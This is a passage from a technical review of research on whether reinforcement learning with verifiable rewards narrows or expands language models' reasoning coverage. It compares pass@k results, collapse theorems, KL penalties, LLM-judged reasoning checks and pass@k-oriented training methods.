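The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models overtook them, usually with tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, a set of 272 problems that includes a lot of physics, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points, or about 25 problems, at k = 128. On AIME 2024, the Oat-Zero and DAPO models started with leads of up to nearly 30 points, but their base models overtook them. The programming and image benchmarks gave similar curves.

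Accuracy on individual problems explains how both can happen at once. After RLVR, the 7-billion-parameter model had more Minerva problems that it solved nearly every time, fewer that it solved only 10 or 20 percent of the time, and more that it never solved.

### What happens during training

For a more controlled test, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH, using GRPO without a KL penalty. They tested it on the training problems, 821 held-out Omni-MATH problems and MATH-500. The table gives pass@1 and pass@256 in percent.

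| Checkpoint | Training problems | Held-out problems | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9 / 67.2 | 10.2 / 69.1 | 34.5 / 96.2 |
| Step 150 | 26.1 / 66.3 | 25.1 / 68.3 | 74.4 / 97.2 |
| Step 300 | 33.6 / 65.3 | 27.1 / 66.6 | 75.4 / 96.0 |
| Step 450 | 42.5 / 64.3 | 28.3 / 63.9 | 76.3 / 95.4 |

Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent while pass@256 fell modestly. By step 450, the number of problems the model could solve within 256 attempts had fallen by about 58 of the 2,000 training problems and 43 of the 821 held-out ones. On the held-out problems, most of the gain in pass@1 came before most of the loss in pass@256. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8, while the next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4.

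The researchers also compared six training algorithms (PPO, GRPO, Reinforce++, RLOO, ReMax and DAPO) on the same problems. To measure how well each one exploited the base model's coverage, they defined a sampling-efficiency gap, the base model's pass@256 minus the trained model's pass@1. The gap would be zero if the trained model reliably solved in one attempt every problem the base model could solve in 256. They report gaps of 42.6 to 43.9 points on the held-out problems. Their detailed results give 41.0 for RLOO and 45.3 for ReMax, but in both sets of figures the gaps differ much less from one another than from zero.

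The gap also reflects how well the model generalises from 2,000 training problems, as well as the algorithm. With GRPO, the gap on the training problems shrank from 41 points at step 150 to 25 at step 450, but on held-out problems it shrank only from 44 to 41. Longer training made more use of the base model's coverage on the training problems, but little of the later improvement carried over to new ones.

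The same results include exceptions to the claim that base models score higher at large k. On the held-out problems, the models trained with PPO, RLOO and Reinforce++ scored between 69.2 and 69.7 percent at k = 256, slightly above the base model's 69.1. On MATH-500, all six trained models beat the base model by one to six problems. Differences this small could be noise, but they don't fit a rule that RLVR always reduces coverage. The comparison uses the GRPO model from step 150, before most of its decline.

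Yue and colleagues then checked whether their own training settings caused the result. Sampling 32 answers per prompt instead of 8 improved pass@128 slightly, but the base model still scored higher. That run lasted only 220 steps, so it didn't test longer training with more samples. Adding a KL penalty with coefficient 0.001 left pass@1 about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is surprising because the penalty should help preserve the base model's coverage, and one run at one small coefficient isn't enough to explain it.

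They also tested whether the trained model fell behind only because its outputs were less varied. They raised its temperature until its outputs were as varied, token by token, as the base model's at a temperature of 0.6. On AMC 2023, this required a temperature of 0.9. The trained model's pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's, so lower randomness explains only part of the loss. The next section covers the other causes.

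### Distillation and supervised fine-tuning

Distillation trains a model on answers written by a stronger one. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B is Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Yue and colleagues found that its pass@k was well above the base model's at every k, which was not true of an RLVR model trained from the same base. The theory predicts this difference, because distillation can teach a model solutions that it would never have sampled itself.

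The two models differed in their training data as well as their training method, so the comparison can't isolate the method. Wu and colleagues controlled for this by training two copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on problems from the same dataset, DeepMath-103K. They trained one with DAPO and the other with supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate worked solutions. The table shows pass@256.

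| Benchmark | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 63.3% | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 50.0% | 63.3% | 56.7% |
| AMC 2023 | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |
| MATH-500 | 96.4% | 99.0% | 95.2% |
| Minerva | 63.2% | 66.9% | 55.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 78.2% | 81.8% | 72.9% |

DAPO beat the base model only on the two AIME sets, by one problem and two problems. It still did better than supervised fine-tuning with a single attempt on some benchmarks, scoring 85.0 percent on MATH-500 against 78.2. On Minerva, DAPO was ahead by 5 points at k = 1 and behind by 12 at k = 256. These losses therefore weren't inevitable for this model and these problems, although supervised fine-tuning had the advantage of seeing solutions.

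### Did the base model already contain the trained model's answers?

Yue and colleagues find that the base model solves more problems than the trained model at large k. They also conclude that the reasoning in the trained model's answers already exists in the base model's distribution. As the softmax argument showed, the base model gives almost any text some probability, so this conclusion is informative only if it gives these answers a useful amount.

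Part of the evidence is a comparison of which problems each model solved. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems, and its RLVR version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of LiveCodeBench problems, the starting model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and one that the starting model had not. These results support the claim, but the samples are small. If training had made no difference and four AIME problems had switched between solved and unsolved by chance, there would be a one-in-eight chance that all four switched in the same direction.

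The other part uses perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a model. It is the exponential of the average of −log p over the text's tokens, where p is the probability the model gives each token. The researchers picked two AIME 2024 problems at random and had both models generate 16 answers to each. The trained model's answers had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the base model's more predictable answers.

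Two problems are a very small sample, and perplexity is poorly suited to this question. Suppose the base model gives each token of a 1,000-token answer probability 0.9. The perplexity is 1.111. If the one token that introduces the key idea instead has probability one in a million, the whole answer becomes 900,000 times less likely, but perplexity rises only to 1.126. Low perplexity shows that the base model gives the trained model's tokens high probability on average. It can't rule out a single rare step, which is where a new idea would most likely be.

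### Counting problems gained and lost

Wu and colleagues counted individual questions instead of comparing averages. They define a model's empirical support as the set of questions for which at least one of n samples passes the check, with a stated n and stated decoding settings. They sort every question into one of four groups by whether it is in this set before and after RLVR. The table gives each model's totals over all benchmarks, which for most models cover science, logic, factual questions and programming as well as mathematics.

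| RLVR model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B, version 1 | 2,400 | 36 | 163 | 805 |
| ProRL-1.5B, version 2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus (14B) | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |
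| OVR-7B (mathematics with images) | 781 | 3 | 4 | 516 |

The number of samples ranged from 256 for OLMo to 8,192 for much of the math testing. Most of the starting models had been distilled from DeepSeek-R1, so the table mainly shows how RLVR affects a model that has already learned from a stronger teacher.

Every model lost more questions than it gained, but some of the differences could be chance. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as Phi-4's 23 to 16 would occur about a third of the time, and one at least as uneven as OLMo's about 15 percent of the time. OVR lost only one more question than it gained. The splits for the two ProRL models and Skywork are far too uneven to be chance, and the AceReason models' net losses are probably real too.

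The ProRL result matters because its developers designed the training to run for a long time without losing variety and reported that it expanded what the model could do. Wu and colleagues also found tasks on which the ProRL model kept an advantage at the largest number of samples they drew. A later section covers the positive results for such models.

Checkpoints from a separate DAPO run on a 1.5-billion-parameter model show the same gradual decline as the experiment by Yue and colleagues. On OlympiadBench, pass@256 fell from 88.0 percent at the start to 79.7 percent at step 300. After 30 steps, the model solved 13 problems it had not solved at the start and no longer solved 22 that it had. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61 relative to the start. On AIME 2025 and Minerva, pass@256 rose slightly above its starting value partway through training but ended below it.

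### The objection that lucky answers count

Most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, so a model with a thousand attempts can be right by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. A program that guessed uniformly at random would solve 12 percent of the problems with 128 guesses, 64 percent with 1,024 and nearly all with 8,192.

Models don't guess uniformly, but luck probably helps the base model more. Wu and colleagues measured how widely each model's 32 answers to each AIME 2024 problem were spread over different final results. Qwen2.5-32B's answers were about as spread out as if they had been divided equally among 11 results, compared with about 3 for its RLVR version, DAPO-Qwen-32B. A model that gives more distinct results has more chances to hit the right one by accident.

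Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, object to the comparisons mainly because pass@k counts a problem as solved even when the model reaches the correct answer through faulty reasoning. In one example, an AIME problem about a rhombus with its corners on a hyperbola, Qwen2.5-32B wrongly assumed that the rhombus was a square and misplaced the point where the diagonals cross, but still got the correct answer, 480.

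Their alternative, CoT-Pass@K, counts a sample only if both the final answer and the chain of thought (the written reasoning that leads to it) are correct. It uses the same estimator as pass@k but replaces the number of correct answers with the number of samples that meet both conditions. If a model gets 4 right answers in 1,024 attempts, all through faulty reasoning, the problem counts as solved under pass@1024 but not under CoT-Pass@1024.

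There are too many solutions to check by hand, so another language model, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, judges them. It checks each solution for calculation errors, logical and conceptual errors, and missing steps, then gives a yes-or-no verdict. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each solution and report results under three rules, which require at least one, a majority or all of the verdicts to be yes.

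Running the judge three times helps if its errors are independent. If it wrongly passes a faulty solution 10 percent of the time, all three runs will pass it only 0.1 percent of the time. But if it consistently misses a certain kind of mistake, three runs are no better than one at catching it. The researchers acknowledge that the judge makes errors and sometimes contradicts itself. They checked cases by hand where a model had a few correct answers but the judge rejected all the reasoning, and they agreed that the errors it had found were serious. These are the right cases to check because they produce the difference between the two metrics, but they can't be used to estimate the judge's overall error rate because they weren't chosen at random.

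The judge could also err in favour of either model. Passing faulty solutions would help the base model, which probably has more lucky answers, so the true gap would be larger than the measured one. Rejecting sound solutions for leaving out steps could hurt the base model, because its answers are much shorter. Wu and colleagues measured an average of about 1,250 tokens per AIME 2024 answer for Qwen2.5-32B and about 6,900 for DAPO-Qwen-32B.

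### Results with checked reasoning

| Comparison | Benchmark | Large-K result, final answers only | Large-K result, reasoning also checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | Base model catches up | RLVR model stays ahead up to K = 1,024 |
| Same pair | MATH-500, AMC 2023 | Base model catches up | Base model catches up |
| Same pair | Minerva | Base model catches up | No improvement from RLVR |
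| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | AIME 2024, AIME 2025 | No clear gap | No clear gap |

Changing the metric reverses the conclusion on AIME for one pair of models. The gap between them was especially large on AIME 2025, which appeared after the training cutoff of Qwen2.5-32B. Wen and colleagues offer two possible reasons why the base model catches up on the older benchmarks MATH-500 and AMC 2023. The problems may be easy enough for it, or it may have seen some of them in pretraining and be recalling their solutions. They attribute the Minerva result to a mismatch with DAPO's training data, which contained only mathematics problems with whole-number answers.

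Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) became more cautious between versions of their paper. In the first, they called pass@k a flawed measure of reasoning and presented CoT-Pass@K as the solution to the puzzle. In the 2026 version, they say instead that RLVR's benefits at large K appear only with a suitable training recipe, hard and uncontaminated benchmarks, and a reliable metric.

Both versions include a theorem about why rewarding only final answers can improve reasoning. If sound reasoning on a given prompt leads to the right answer with probability α, and faulty reasoning does so with a lower probability β, the average GRPO advantage is positive for sound reasoning and negative for faulty reasoning. With α = 0.9, β = 0.1 and sound reasoning in a tenth of the samples, the averages are about +1.9 and −0.2. Training therefore makes sound reasoning more common on that prompt.

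This is consistent with the view that RLVR only sharpens, because the reasoning that becomes more frequent is a kind the model already samples. It also concerns averages, so any particular faulty solution that reaches the right answer still gets a positive advantage. In a reproduction of the DAPO training by Wen and colleagues, the model eventually answered most training questions correctly nearly every time. On the median such question, the judge still found faults in the reasoning behind about 30 percent of the correct answers. When every answer in a group is correct, they all get the same reward, so GRPO has no signal left for fixing those faults.

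### How far the hand checks and code results answer the objection

Yue and colleagues had already checked for lucky answers by reading the reasoning behind every correct answer to the hardest problems each model solved, those it got right in fewer than 5 percent of attempts. On GSM8K, the base model solved 25 such problems and had at least one sound solution to 24 of them. The trained model also solved 25 and had at least one sound solution to 23. On the image benchmarks, each model had a sound solution to 7 of 8 such problems.

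However, GSM8K consists of school arithmetic, and the dispute is about hard problems. For AIME 2024, the researchers removed problems that the model could occasionally answer without any reasoning, which left 18 of the 30. Among these, the base model correctly answered 7 hard problems. One was ambiguous, and 5 of the other 6 had a sound solution. The trained model correctly answered 6, and 4 of them had a sound solution. A result of 5 out of 6 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 36 to over 99 percent. Removing the guessable problems also limited the check to those where luck was least likely.

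The filtered results also support their case, because the 7-billion-parameter base model still overtook its trained version on the remaining 18 problems. But the filter removes only problems whose answers the model can guess outright. It wouldn't necessarily remove one like the rhombus problem, where faulty reasoning led to the right number.

The programming results show more clearly that luck can't be the whole explanation for the crossing curves. A program that passes a full set of unit tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, yet the starting models still overtook the trained ones on the programming benchmarks. The question-level counts for at least one model agree, since version 1 of ProRL gained 16 problems and lost 37 across three programming benchmarks.

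But Wen and colleagues found the opposite on LiveCodeBench with other models. AceReason-Nemotron-7B clearly outperformed its starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on most versions of the benchmark, up to K = 1,024. Skywork-OR1-7B outperformed the same starting model on version 6, and the difference came from the medium and hard problems.

Wu and colleagues also tested both pairs and found almost no difference with 2,048 samples. On version 6, the starting model solved 64.1 percent of problems, AceReason 63.4 and Skywork 62.6. The starting model may have caught up between 1,024 and 2,048 samples, or the problem subsets and sampling settings may have differed. Until someone reruns both evaluations under the same conditions, these models aren't good evidence for either side.

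Automatic answer checking can also disadvantage the base model. On Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles, Wu and colleagues found that the base model often gave answers in a form the checker didn't accept, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. ProRL had trained on these puzzles and generally used the right form. To compensate, Wu and colleagues changed the prompts and the answer extraction. Without such changes, a model that had only learned the format would appear to have learned to solve new puzzles.

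### What a finite k can't show

Even with perfect checking, the result depends on where the experimenter stops. The table shows how often each model solved a Reasoning Gym task that requires colouring a graph with 20 vertices.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 64 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before RLVR | 0% | 18.7% | 40.6% | 76.2% | 90.1% |
| ProRL | 88.1% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

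Someone who stopped at 1,024 samples could report that RLVR had made more than half the problems solvable for the first time. At 4,096 samples, RLVR's lead is about 10 points, and it might disappear with more. The numbers are also rough. If the 40.6 percent figure were exact, doubling the samples could raise it on average to at most 65 percent, not 76.

After 8,192 failures in a row, the success probability is probably below 0.00037, but it may not be zero. Likewise, a problem that a model seems unable to solve after RLVR may still be solvable. Suppose RLVR lowers the success probability on a problem from 0.02 to 0.005. With 128 samples, the chance of solving it at least once falls from 92 to 47 percent, so the problem will often look lost. With 1,024 samples, the chance is over 99 percent both before and after RLVR. Many of the losses at k = 128 or 256 may therefore be problems that became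 harder to solve, not impossible.

With 100 samples, ProRL can do things on the graph task that its starting model mostly can't. Whether the answers had any useful probability before training is a separate question, and the base model's 90 percent at 4,096 samples is more relevant to it. Much of the disagreement over whether RLVR "expands" ability comes from using that word for both questions.

### What an average hides

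The average pass@k can stay the same while the set of solved problems changes. On a LiveBench language task with 50 questions, AceReason-Nemotron-7B and its starting model each solved 12, but only 10 were the same, so the trained model had gained two and lost two. On OlympiadBench, OLMo's pass@256 fell from 49.9 to 49.3 percent. It gained 47 problems and lost 51, a net loss of 4 out of 675.

A study that reports only averages could miss real gains of this kind, but some of the turnover in which problems are solved is chance. If two models each have a success probability of 1/256 on a problem, then with 256 samples each there is a 46 percent chance that exactly one of them solves it. Two independent runs of the same model would also produce apparent gains and losses, and comparing them would show how many to expect without training.

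Question-level counts also miss some changes. A question counts as preserved if both models solve it at least once in 8,192 attempts, even if RLVR lowered the success probability from 0.5 to 0.001. It also counts as preserved if the base model had three different methods and the trained model kept only one. Estimates of each question's success probability before and after training, with error bars, would reveal the first kind of change, but detecting the second would require comparing the solutions.

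## Why does reinforcement learning lose coverage that the base model had?

Reinforcement learning can make the best answer to a prompt less likely even when every reward is exact and the average reward is rising. This can happen in a single step of REINFORCE. Suppose a model gives three answers with probabilities 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1 and rewards 1, 0.9 and 0, so the expected reward is 0.820. Each answer has its own logit, the score that the softmax turns into a probability. The exact gradient for each logit is the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward.

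| Answer | Probability | Reward | Change in logit (step size 1) | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.100 | 1 | 0.1 × 0.18 = +0.018 | 0.097 |
| Second-best | 0.800 | 0.9 | 0.8 × 0.08 = +0.064 | 0.815 |
| Useless | 0.100 | 0 | 0.1 × (−0.82) = −0.082 | 0.088 |

The expected reward rises to about 0.831, but the probability of the best answer falls from 0.100 to about 0.097. The best answer's advantage is more than twice that of the second-best answer, but the second-best answer is eight times as probable, so its logit rises more. For a small step, an answer gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the probability-weighted average of all the logit changes, which here is 0.045.

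After about thirty steps, the best answer's probability is a little under 0.08. By then the useless answer has almost no probability left, and the best answer slowly starts to gain on the second-best.

The best answer's probability falls much further if the useless 0.1 is spread over many answers instead of one. Each useless answer is then so rare that its logit hardly moves. As the second-best answer's logit rises, all the other answers, including the best one, lose probability at nearly the same rate. For very many useless answers and small steps, the equations have an exact solution, in which the best answer's probability falls to about 0.008 while the expected reward rises to 0.90. If the second-best answer earns a reward of 0.95 instead of 0.9, the best answer's probability falls to about 6 in a million.

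### The collapse theorem

In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang and colleagues turn this effect into a theorem. Their task has one prompt. The base model gives the best answer with probability 1/6 and an answer worth 1 − 3ε with probability 1/3, and it divides the rest among about 1/ε useless answers. The response coverage is 6, so best-of-N finds the best answer in six draws on average. REINFORCE with exact gradients can't settle within ε of the maximum reward without first passing through a policy whose response coverage is at least

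(1/7)·exp(1/(4√ε)).

With learning rate α, it also needs at least exp(1/(4√ε))/(630·α·√ε) steps. The expected reward keeps rising while coverage collapses.

These bounds are informative only at high accuracy. The theorem guarantees response coverage of at least 1.7 for ε = 0.01, which is uninformative, but about 390 for ε = 0.001 and about 10 billion for ε = 0.0001. The policy also loses at most 3ε in reward by concentrating on the second-best answer, so the collapse hardly affects average reward. It matters when a nearly correct answer isn't good enough, for example when a program passes every test but one.

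The theorem also holds with a KL penalty towards the base model, whatever its strength β. The penalty in effect replaces the reward r(y) with r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_base(y)), so an answer that is rarer than in the base model gets a bonus. But for the policy to end up within ε of the maximum reward in this task, β can be at most about 2.2ε. For ε = 0.01, an answer that has become 100 times rarer gets a bonus of only 0.10, and the gradient multiplies that bonus by the answer's current, very low probability. The penalty does help a little, since the lower bound on the number of steps is far worse without it, growing like exp(1/(16ε)).

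KL regularisation in this direction protects rare answers only weakly, because it averages over the trained model's answers. If a model stopped giving an answer that had probability 0.01 under the base model, and kept its other answers in the same proportions, its KL divergence from the base model would be only −log(0.99), or about 0.01. The reverse divergence, which averages over the base model's answers, would be infinite.

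### Resetting the reference

The alternative is to penalize the policy strongly for moving away from a reference, and to replace that reference periodically with the latest policy. As an earlier section explained, the exact solution to each round multiplies every answer's probability by exp(r(y)/β) and rescales. This raises each answer's logit by r(y)/β, however rare the answer is, so the best answer always gains probability. In the three-answer example with β = 1, its probability rises from 0.100 to 0.116 in the first round and reaches 0.90 after 43 rounds.

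Real training solves each round only approximately, and the errors can build up. Huang and colleagues prove that the method tolerates these errors if each new policy's KL divergence from the exact solution is at most 1/(64·C_base·T²·log(eT)), where C_base is the base model's response coverage and T is the number of rounds. The final reward is then at most β·log(2·C_base)/T below the maximum. On most prompts, every policy during training gives an optimal answer at least half as often as the base model did.

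The conditions are strict, with an allowed divergence of about 5 × 10^−8 when C_base = 6 and T = 100. For the same T, "most prompts" means at least 79 percent, and the remaining fifth could include the hardest ones.

Resets also help only if training takes several gradient steps between them. Immediately after a reset, the policy equals the reference and the penalty's gradient is zero, so the first step is an ordinary REINFORCE step. In a simulation with exact gradients and a second-best reward of 0.8, REINFORCE with a fixed penalty took 7,364 steps to reach an expected reward of 0.99. Resetting every 100 steps reduced this to 2,911 steps, and resetting every 10 steps reduced it to 520. Huang and colleagues note that developers commonly take only one to four steps per batch, often with no penalty.

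The table shows how their results apply to methods in use. The positive results are for simplified versions of these methods.

| Method | Reference policy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE with a KL penalty to the base model | Base model | Coverage can collapse |
| PPO and GRPO with a KL penalty and resets, as in DeepSeek-R1 and ProRL | Periodically updated | Guarantee governed by the base model's coverage |
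| Training of Kimi K1.5 and K2, from the company Moonshot AI | Latest policy | Guarantee governed by the base model's coverage |
| REBEL, which fits reward differences between pairs of answers, when both come from the latest policy | Latest policy | Guarantee governed by the base model's coverage |
| Online DPO | Base model | Prone to the same collapse |
| DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, which clip updates but have no KL penalty | None | Open question |

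PPO without clipping takes on the order of C_base·B³/ε³ gradient steps, where B bounds the size of the features times the size of the reward's weights. Best-of-N needs only C_base/ε draws per prompt, but must repeat them for every new prompt. Clipping limits how much a change in an answer's probability can count in an update. This reduces the number of samples needed when those changes are large, but clipping alone doesn't protect coverage in this analysis.

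The Kimi method has no explicit penalty. In an exact round, β·log(π_new/π_old) equals the reward minus a constant that depends on the prompt. Kimi training fits this equation by least squares, with the average reward in place of the constant. The resulting error is equivalent to adding β²·KL(π_old, π_new)² to the loss. KL in this direction penalises dropping rare answers, but the added term also slows progress, and the bound on the number of steps grows as ε^(−7/2) instead of ε^(−3).

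### Why pass-or-fail rewards need another explanation

The collapse theorem relies on a second-best answer with almost the highest reward, but RLVR usually gives only 0 or 1. The expected reward on a single prompt is then the success probability, so small steps along the exact gradient never lower that probability. With a KL penalty, the success probability still never drops below the base model's, because the penalised objective starts at that value and only rises.

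Individual correct answers can still become rarer, and pass@k doesn't measure this loss. If the first two answers in the example both earned a reward of 1, one step would raise the success probability from 0.900 to 0.914 but lower the first answer's probability from 0.100 to 0.095.

Sampling noise can lower the success probability under some algorithms. Suppose REINFORCE subtracts a constant 0.5 from every reward and the model samples a rare wrong answer. The update lowers that answer's probability and can shift most of the difference to a more common wrong answer. GRPO avoids this when every answer has its own logit. Its advantages add up to zero within a group, so an update raises the logits of sampled correct answers, lowers those of sampled wrong answers and leaves the rest unchanged. The odds of a correct answer therefore can't fall, whichever answers the model samples.

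With GRPO, then, coverage loss depends on shared parameters. Two answers to the same prompt may share their opening steps, so making a wrong one less likely can also make a correct one less likely. Different prompts also share parameters. Suppose that a single parameter sets the log-odds of a short method over a long one. Easy prompts need the short method and have success probability p = 0.5, while hard prompts need the long one and have p = 0.001. The gradient from each prompt is proportional to p(1 − p), so an easy prompt has about 250 times the influence of a hard one. By the time training has raised p to 0.9 on the easy prompts, it has lowered p to 0.00011 on the hard ones. This nearly matches the coverage-collapse example from the opening section, and it happens with exact gradients and 0/1 rewards.

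Huang and colleagues designed their collapse theorem to exclude sampling noise and shared parameters, which they mention as separate difficulties studied in earlier work, so it doesn't explain the losses in the pass@k experiments with 0/1 rewards. Their positive results allow for shared parameters but assume that one set of weights on the model's features reproduces the reward on every prompt. This assumption fails in the two-method example, where the weight would have to be positive for easy prompts and negative for hard ones. If the model had a feature that distinguished easy prompts from hard ones, the assumption could hold, and an exact round would raise the success probability on both.

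Graded rewards are used in programming, where the reward can be the share of tests a program passes. Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct this way with GRPO. On held-out CodeContests problems, pass@1 rose from 21.1 to 25.7 percent and pass@128 fell from 54.1 to 51.6. Programs that pass most of the tests may have displaced fully correct ones, as the theorem would suggest, but the paper doesn't test this. When programs were rewarded only for passing every test, pass@1 fell to 9.2 percent and pass@128 to 22.7. Since pass@1 fell as well, this second run looks like failed training rather than sharpening.

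### Correct answers that are present but rare

*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) reports that the losses occur mainly on "boundary" prompts, which the base model can answer correctly but seldom does. On these prompts, the base model's probability of success on a single attempt, p, is below 0.1, but it has at least a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. This puts p between about 0.002 and 0.1. The paper classifies other prompts as easy (p above 0.6), reachable (0.1 to 0.6) or out of reach.

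The proposed mechanism begins with groups that contain no correct answer. With eight answers per group, 92 percent of groups have no correct answer when the probability of a correct answer, p, is 0.01, and 66 percent have none when p is 0.05. GRPO learns nothing from these groups, while updates from other prompts keep changing the shared parameters and making the model's answers less varied. The rare correct answers may disappear before training has sampled them often enough to reinforce them. This explanation requires p to fall early, because if p stayed at 0.01, a hundred visits to a prompt would produce about eight correct answers.

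Zhou also gives a simple mathematical model in which training ends with only correct answers to a prompt if p starts above some threshold, and only wrong ones if it starts below. Pass@k then rises on prompts that start above the threshold and falls on those that start below it. Zhou acknowledges that the model assumes this outcome rather than deriving it from GRPO.

The proposed remedy, Per-Problem Base Anchoring, draws eight answers per prompt from the frozen base model every 100 training steps. If at least one is correct, the prompt gets ordinary GRPO training. Otherwise, a KL penalty towards the base model replaces the reward on that prompt. The rule protects about 70 percent of prompts and adds about 1 percent to the number of answers generated. The test is noisy because a prompt that the base model answers correctly 5 percent of the time has a one-in-three chance of getting ordinary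 training.

Zhou trained Qwen2.5-7B on Omni-MATH with three random seeds, for 1,000 updates each. On the test problems, the base model scored 10.2 percent at pass@1 and 69.1 percent at pass@256. GRPO averaged 25.1 and 68.3 percent, and anchoring averaged 29.0 and 73.0 percent. GRPO's 0.8-point drop at pass@256 is about as large as the variation between seeds, so by itself it is weak evidence of lost coverage. On MATH-500, GRPO raised pass@256 from 96.2 to 97.2 percent.

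The table below shows results from one run of each of several alternatives, on a separate set of 3,000 prompts. The last column is the change from the base model, in percentage points.

| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 | Change in pass@256 on boundary prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 25.0 | 68.4 | −39 |
| GRPO stopped at step 300 | 25.0 | 70.2 | −16 |
| KL penalty on all prompts | 23.8 | 70.3 | −18 |
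| Bonus for varied output (entropy) | 22.9 | 70.8 | −13 |
| Anchoring of a random 70% of prompts | 22.4 | 69.7 | −24 |
| Removal of the prompts that anchoring would protect | 26.7 | 70.5 | −12 |
| Per-Problem Base Anchoring | 28.8 | 73.2 | +2 |

Two details fit poorly with the idea that the model loses coverage on a prompt because it sampled no correct answers to that prompt during training. The model never trained on these 3,000 held-out prompts, so any loss of coverage on them must have come through the shared parameters. Removing hard prompts from training also helped more than it should have if those prompts had merely failed to provide a signal.

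Zhou's numbers also need checking. The paper reports that GRPO lost an average of 654 boundary prompts but only 201 prompts overall, which is impossible if the boundary prompts are part of the total. The first GRPO run's pass@1 and pass@256 on both benchmarks also match, to a tenth of a point, those Yue and colleagues published for a GRPO checkpoint after 150 steps. The base model's figures match too. The paper describes the runs' results as direct measurements, but independent training runs would rarely agree so closely. Until someone checks the per-prompt records, the study is more useful for suggesting that anchoring works than as evidence that it does.

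The anchoring penalty uses the KL direction that penalizes lost answers only weakly, and it relies on samples from the current model. Zhou notes that it therefore can't restore an answer that the model has stopped producing. Huang and colleagues cite approaches from 2025 that use the opposite KL direction or protect low-probability tokens during updates. Protecting tokens could be enough when a correct answer is rare because of one unusual step, as in the perplexity example in the previous section.

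### Training for several samples at once

Ordinary RLVR maximises the success rate of a single attempt, so success over many attempts can suffer. A developer who plans to draw k answers can optimise pass@k instead. On a prompt with success probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so optimising it multiplies the single-attempt gradient by the derivative, k(1 − p)^(k−1). This factor is tiny on prompts that k attempts would almost certainly solve and close to k on very hard ones.

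In the two-method example, an easy prompt has 250 times the influence of a hard one under ordinary training, but only twice the influence with k = 8. With k = 16, the hard prompt has about 130 times the influence of the easy one. The shared parameter then moves towards the long method, which raises pass@16 but lowers pass@1. Raising k changes only the weight of a correct answer after the model has sampled one, so it doesn't make the first correct answer easier to find.

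Bagirov and colleagues optimise max@k, the expected best reward among k answers, which equals pass@k when rewards are 0 or 1. From a group of n answers, they form every subset of size k. To compute an answer's new reward, they add up the best reward from each subset that contains it and divide by the total number of subsets. With n = 8, k = 4 and one correct answer, the correct answer gets 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.214. With four correct answers, each correct answer gets 0.5 and each wrong answer gets 0.486. This gap is 20 times smaller, so training changes the model less on prompts that it already solves often.

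For 0/1 rewards, standardising these values in the usual GRPO way gives the same advantages as ordinary GRPO, because all correct answers in a group share one value and all wrong answers share another. The only difference is that groups with fewer than k wrong answers no longer contribute. Graded rewards take more than two values, so the objective still changes the advantages after standardising.

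The researchers also derive a version for off-policy training, which reuses each batch for several updates even though the model has changed since generating it. The exact correction for this change multiplies the probability ratios of all k answers in a subset. They approximate it by assuming that every ratio is close to 1. They trained the models for one pass over 2,490 CodeContests problems, sampling eight answers per problem and using the share of passed tests as the reward. The table gives results in percent.

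| Training | CodeContests pass@1 | CodeContests pass@128 | LiveCodeBench pass@1 | LiveCodeBench pass@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 21.1 | 54.1 | 21.1 | 51.0 |
| GRPO | 25.7 | 51.6 | 26.8 | 49.3 |
| Reward only for the best answer in each group | 25.2 | 52.8 | 24.8 | 51.7 |
| max@k, leave-one-out baseline | 25.6 | 47.2 | 26.2 | 45.8 |
| max@k, standardised as in GRPO | 26.0 | 52.2 | 27.1 | 50.5 |
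| max@k, off-policy | 24.8 | 55.3 | 27.2 | 52.4 |

Only the off-policy version beat the starting model at pass@128 on both benchmarks. Its lead on CodeContests was 1.2 points, or about three of the 276 test problems. Its pass@1 was slightly lower than GRPO's on CodeContests and slightly higher on LiveCodeBench. On MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, it raised pass@1 from 6.2 to 12.8 percent and pass@128 from 55.4 to 64.9 percent.

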